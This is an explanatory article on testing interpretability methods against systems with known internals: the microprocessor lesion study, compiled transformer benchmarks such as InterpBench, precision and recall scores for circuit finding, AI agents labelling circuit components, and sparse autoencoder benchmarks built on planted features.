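The chip has no "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors", although the usual reasoning would identify some among the 186. Its transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Suppose that one transistor matters only when an addition carries a digit into the last place, and that only Donkey Kong performs such an addition before its first image. Among the games tested, the lesion would stop only Donkey Kong, but it would also stop any other program that needed the same sum.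 With three games, about 10% of the transistors that mattered at all appeared to be specific to one game. Testing more games would probably have reduced that share, which is a reason to trust ablation results in language models more when they cover many tasks, such as the 46 that Han and colleagues used.

Other standard analyses also produced results that looked like findings about a brain:

| Analysis | Apparent finding | Known fact about the chip |
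|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors are tuned to brightness | The five that Jonas and Kording illustrate have no direct role in brightness |
| Averaging activity over small regions, roughly as fMRI does | Regions have their own rhythms | The rhythms are a by-product of the computation |
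| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | In Donkey Kong, two parts of the instruction decoder communicate | The parts work independently |

The last analysis found some true connections, but it also missed one in Pitfall, from the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, to other storage on the chip. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. The matches were correct but explained little about how the chip computes.

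Jonas and Kording acknowledge the objection that a chip is very unlike a brain, but reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. Neurons are noisy and slow, work in parallel, and have far more inputs than a transistor, and the brain evolved without a plan. The chip has one kind of element, no randomness and few modules, and Jonas and Kording could record or alter any part of it. They see little reason to expect the same methods to reveal more in a brain.

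This reply is convincing about the logic of the methods. If a part can be necessary for one of three behaviours without being specialised for it, then inferring specialisation from necessity is unsafe in a brain too. But the experiment does not give an error rate for neuroscience. Lesion studies in people usually examine damage to a whole region rather than one cell, and Jonas and Kording concede that disabling the console's entire graphics chip might separate functions roughly. They also wanted to explain how the chip computes, which is a higher standard than locating a function.

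### Programs turned into weights

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that converts a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple program of this kind, frac_prevs, as its introductory example. At each position in a text, frac_prevs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far have been "x". Its circuit consists of an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and an attention head.

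| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | b | x | b |
| First layer's MLP: 1 if the token is x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second layer's head: average so far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

In a simplified version, each token enters the network as two numbers, (1, 0) for x and (0, 1) for anything else. The MLP multiplies them by the weights 1 and 0 and adds the results to produce a third number, which is 1 for x and 0 for anything else. An attention head calculates a score for each position up to the current one and attends more to positions with higher scores. If the weights that produce the scores are all zero, it attends equally to all of these positions and averages their third numbers. If the first three tokens are x, another token and x, the head's output at position 3 is ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 ≈ 0.67. The program specifies what the MLP and the attention head do, so researchers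 don't have to infer it.

Networks made this way are poor imitations of trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the networks' weights and activations are zero and that their features never overlap. A method could succeed on these networks simply because almost everything outside the circuit is zero.

Gupta and colleagues therefore used the compiled networks as templates for training new ones, by swapping activations between inputs. Suppose the new network is reading "x b x b", for which the last answer is 0.5, and the researchers replace its MLP's output with the output for "b b x b". The same swap would make the compiled network answer 0.25, so training pushes the new network to answer 0.25 too. The researchers also swap the activations of components outside the circuit, and training then pushes the network to keep its answer of 0.5. They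 continued until the network gave the intended answer after both kinds of swap every time on held-out inputs.

The resulting weights were distributed much like those of an ordinary network trained on the same task. Circuit-finding methods also behaved more as they do on ordinary networks. *InterpBench* contains 86 networks, 85 of them from compiled programs.

Even here, the ground truth is certain only for the kinds of intervention used in training. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only components in the circuit affected the output, but when they set activations to zero, some components outside it did too. The training allows such components to contribute a constant amount, which zeroing removes. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be "entirely true", although they note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

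### Scores for finding circuits

In the 2024 tests on 16 of these networks, the ACDC method did significantly better than three of the four other methods. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues repeated the comparison on a new selection of 16 networks and added two methods of their own.

ACDC tests connections by removing them one at a time, and leaves out of the circuit those that barely affect the output. EAP applies attribution patching to connections, and EAP-IG averages its estimates over several steps. Subnetwork probing trains a set of switches to turn off as much of the network as possible without changing its behaviour. The first new method, GCL, learns to recognise circuits from 25 other purpose-built networks whose circuits are known. The second adapts PGExplainer, a tool for explaining another type of network.

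Precision is the share of a method's selected connections that belong to the circuit, and recall is the share of the circuit's connections that the method selected. If a circuit has 18 connections and a method selects 14, of which 10 are correct, its precision is 10/14, or 0.71, and its recall is 10/18, or 0.56, which are almost exactly ACDC's median scores.

In the table, precision and recall are medians for selections no larger than the true circuit. The last column shows how well the selected connections preserved the network's behaviour, averaged over a range of selection sizes. Higher is better in every column.

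| Method | Precision | Recall | Behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.956 |
| EAP | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.831 |
| EAP-IG | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.945 |
| GCL | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.820 |
| PGExplainer, adapted | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.894 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.952 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.861 |

The median circuit contained 5.7% of the connections, so random selection would have a precision of about 0.06. All the methods did far better, but each missed at least 40% of a typical circuit.

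Researchers often report a more flattering score, the AUROC, which is the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it. GCL's median AUROC was 0.946, but a method can score that high with a precision of about a half. In a hypothetical network of 1,000 connections, 50 belong to the circuit. A method ranks 25 of those 50 first, then 95 wrong connections, then the other 25 correct ones, and then the rest. The first 25 rank above every wrong connection and the other 25 rank above 90% of them, so the AUROC is 0.95. But half of the top 50 connections are wrong.

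Researchers can calculate only the last column for an ordinary model. Subnetwork probing on connections preserved behaviour almost as well as ACDC did, but half of its selected connections were wrong in the median case. A set of connections can therefore reproduce what a network does without being the circuit the network was trained to use. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for this kind of research, scores for preserved behaviour also depend on how researchers switch off the rest of the network, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of methods.

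The benchmark is less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of the *InterpBench* networks because their circuits duplicated those of eight others. They tried to add 30 more programs but could use only eight, mainly because the trained networks did not reproduce the programs' behaviour. The sample therefore favours programs that this training method can easily reproduce in a network.

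### Scores for naming components

After finding the right components, a researcher still has to work out what they do. Khan and colleagues labelled 163 components in 84 *InterpBench* circuits with one of five roles. In frac_prevs, for example, they labelled the MLP an "indicator" and the attention head an "aggregator". They then gave the circuits to AI agents, which observed each component, proposed a role and tested it by changing activations.

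The best agent chose the right role for 79% of the components. Always answering "mapper" would have been right 44% of the time, since 72 of the 163 components are mappers. When the agents had to describe the component in their own words, the best average score was 0.59 out of 1. The agents did better at working out the purpose of the whole circuit, and the best was right in 83% of cases. But they could see examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs, so they could have inferred some of these answers without understanding the components. The stronger agents usually proposed reasonable hypotheses, and most of their failures came later, from incomplete tests or code that did not run.

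### Planting features for a sparse autoencoder to find

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on artificial activations generated from feature directions they chose. They train the SAE on the activations alone, then compare the directions it learns with the ones they chose.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space. As in the earlier example with three features, each activation combines the directions of the features present, here typically about 34. Some features are much more common than others, and some can occur only with a broader feature, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

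They paired each SAE feature with the planted feature closest to it in direction, and measured how well one detected the other. In this setting, precision is the share of the SAE feature's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the planted feature's occurrences that it detects. The two combine into F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose that a planted feature occurs 1,000 times:

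| SAE setting | Times active | Times correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few features active at once | 900 | 810 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| More features active at once | 1,250 | 950 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

These numbers are invented, but the SAEs showed the same trade-off. The best type reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Simple probes trained with the correct labels, which SAEs do not receive, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was present in the activations and easy to read.

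The 0.88 figure also excludes planted features that no SAE feature matched. The SAEs had 4,096 features, so they could match at most a quarter of the 16,384 planted ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the SAEs too small on purpose because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* counted how many planted features SAEs recovered when they had exactly as many features as were planted. It placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the planted features and three other types recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. The SAEs still reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the activations, so reconstruction quality did not show how many features they had missed.

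The share of features an SAE recovers depends heavily on both the method and the data. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, which differs mainly in applying its limit to a batch of activations rather than to each activation, recovered 3 of the 3,200. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a new training algorithm recovered nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions, but its data were easier because each activation contained only three features.

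Planted features can also expose mistakes in how researchers compare SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench*, SAEs that select active features one at a time, each the best match to the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, reconstructed activations best but recovered the planted features poorly. When the planted directions overlapped more, these SAEs' reconstructions improved but the features they learned got worse. They were apparently using accidental overlaps to fit the activations.

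In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used the same artificial data to test the scores researchers use to rank SAEs on real language models. To compute one of these scores, spurious correlation removal, researchers train a deliberately biased classifier, for example on data in which every doctor is male. They then remove the SAE features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. On Chanin's version of this score, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE made from the planted features. When the test removed 500 features instead of the usual ten, better SAEs tended to score worse (correlation −0.64).

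Another score, which measures how well a few SAE features can identify a concept, rose with the true quality of the SAE, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts that involved at least one feature within the SAE's capacity. Chanin could not test the scores that rate written descriptions of features, because artificial features have no meaning to describe.

### From built networks to ordinary ones

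Researchers want to know how these methods perform on networks that nobody designed in detail. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to find unique or provably correct circuits for such networks, so they cannot check directly whether the scores also hold for these networks.

Brain researchers face a similar gap when they use a map from ten dissected brains to label activity in a living person. But the donors and the living person are all human, so if the donors are reasonably typical, the error in a leave-one-out test on their brains is a fair estimate of the error for the next person. Built networks are not a sample of ordinary networks, so leaving one out and testing a method on it, as Tan and colleagues did, estimates the method's error only for other networks built in the same way.

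If a method found the circuit perfectly in all 16 test networks, and these were a random sample, its true failure rate could still be as high as 17% (the upper limit with 95% confidence, since 0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). That limit would apply to other small networks with one compiled program each, but not to a language model trained on ordinary text.

Researchers can narrow the gap by making the built systems more realistic. *InterpBench* reproduces the weight distributions of ordinary networks, and *SynthSAEBench* reproduces several known weaknesses of SAEs, including their poor performance compared with probes. These similarities are useful evidence, but they cover only the properties that somebody thought to compare. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn of "unknown unknowns" and acknowledge that they had to guess how many features a language model has and how much the features' directions overlap. They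 also designed their artificial features as straight directions, which may not be true of every concept in a real model.

Failures on known systems seem to generalize better than successes. Gupta and colleagues, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, argue that a method that fails on a small, known system is unlikely to work on a large, unknown one. A failure refutes the claim that a method is reliable in general, and the perfect SAE's low score shows that a ranking can be wrong even when nothing is wrong with the SAE. Still, a built system can be harder to analyze than a real one in some respects. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until they made no errors. EAP depends on gradients, so its poor results in their tests may be partly due to how they built the networks.

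Chanin found a similar dependence in the score for removing spurious correlations. At the usual setting, the score's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variations of the artificial data. The score also failed a test that needs no planted features. At the same setting, it fell during training for two of the four SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. If the score were accurate, training would have made those SAEs worse.

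Built networks also have a single correct circuit to find, whereas ordinary networks may not have one. The training in *InterpBench* penalises any influence on the result from components outside that circuit. An ordinary network may contain backup components or several circuits that produce the same behaviour, and a method's score on *InterpBench* does not show how it would perform on such a network.

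Khan and colleagues tested their agents on purpose-built networks and then on an ordinary one, Llama-3-8B, where other researchers had already described a circuit for adding three numbers. One agent explained eight of the circuit's ten components correctly, and another explained six correctly and three partly. The standard for correctness was the earlier researchers' interpretation, not a known design, so an agent that repeated a wrong interpretation would still score well. Khan and colleagues also note that agents may be recalling published accounts of well-known circuits.
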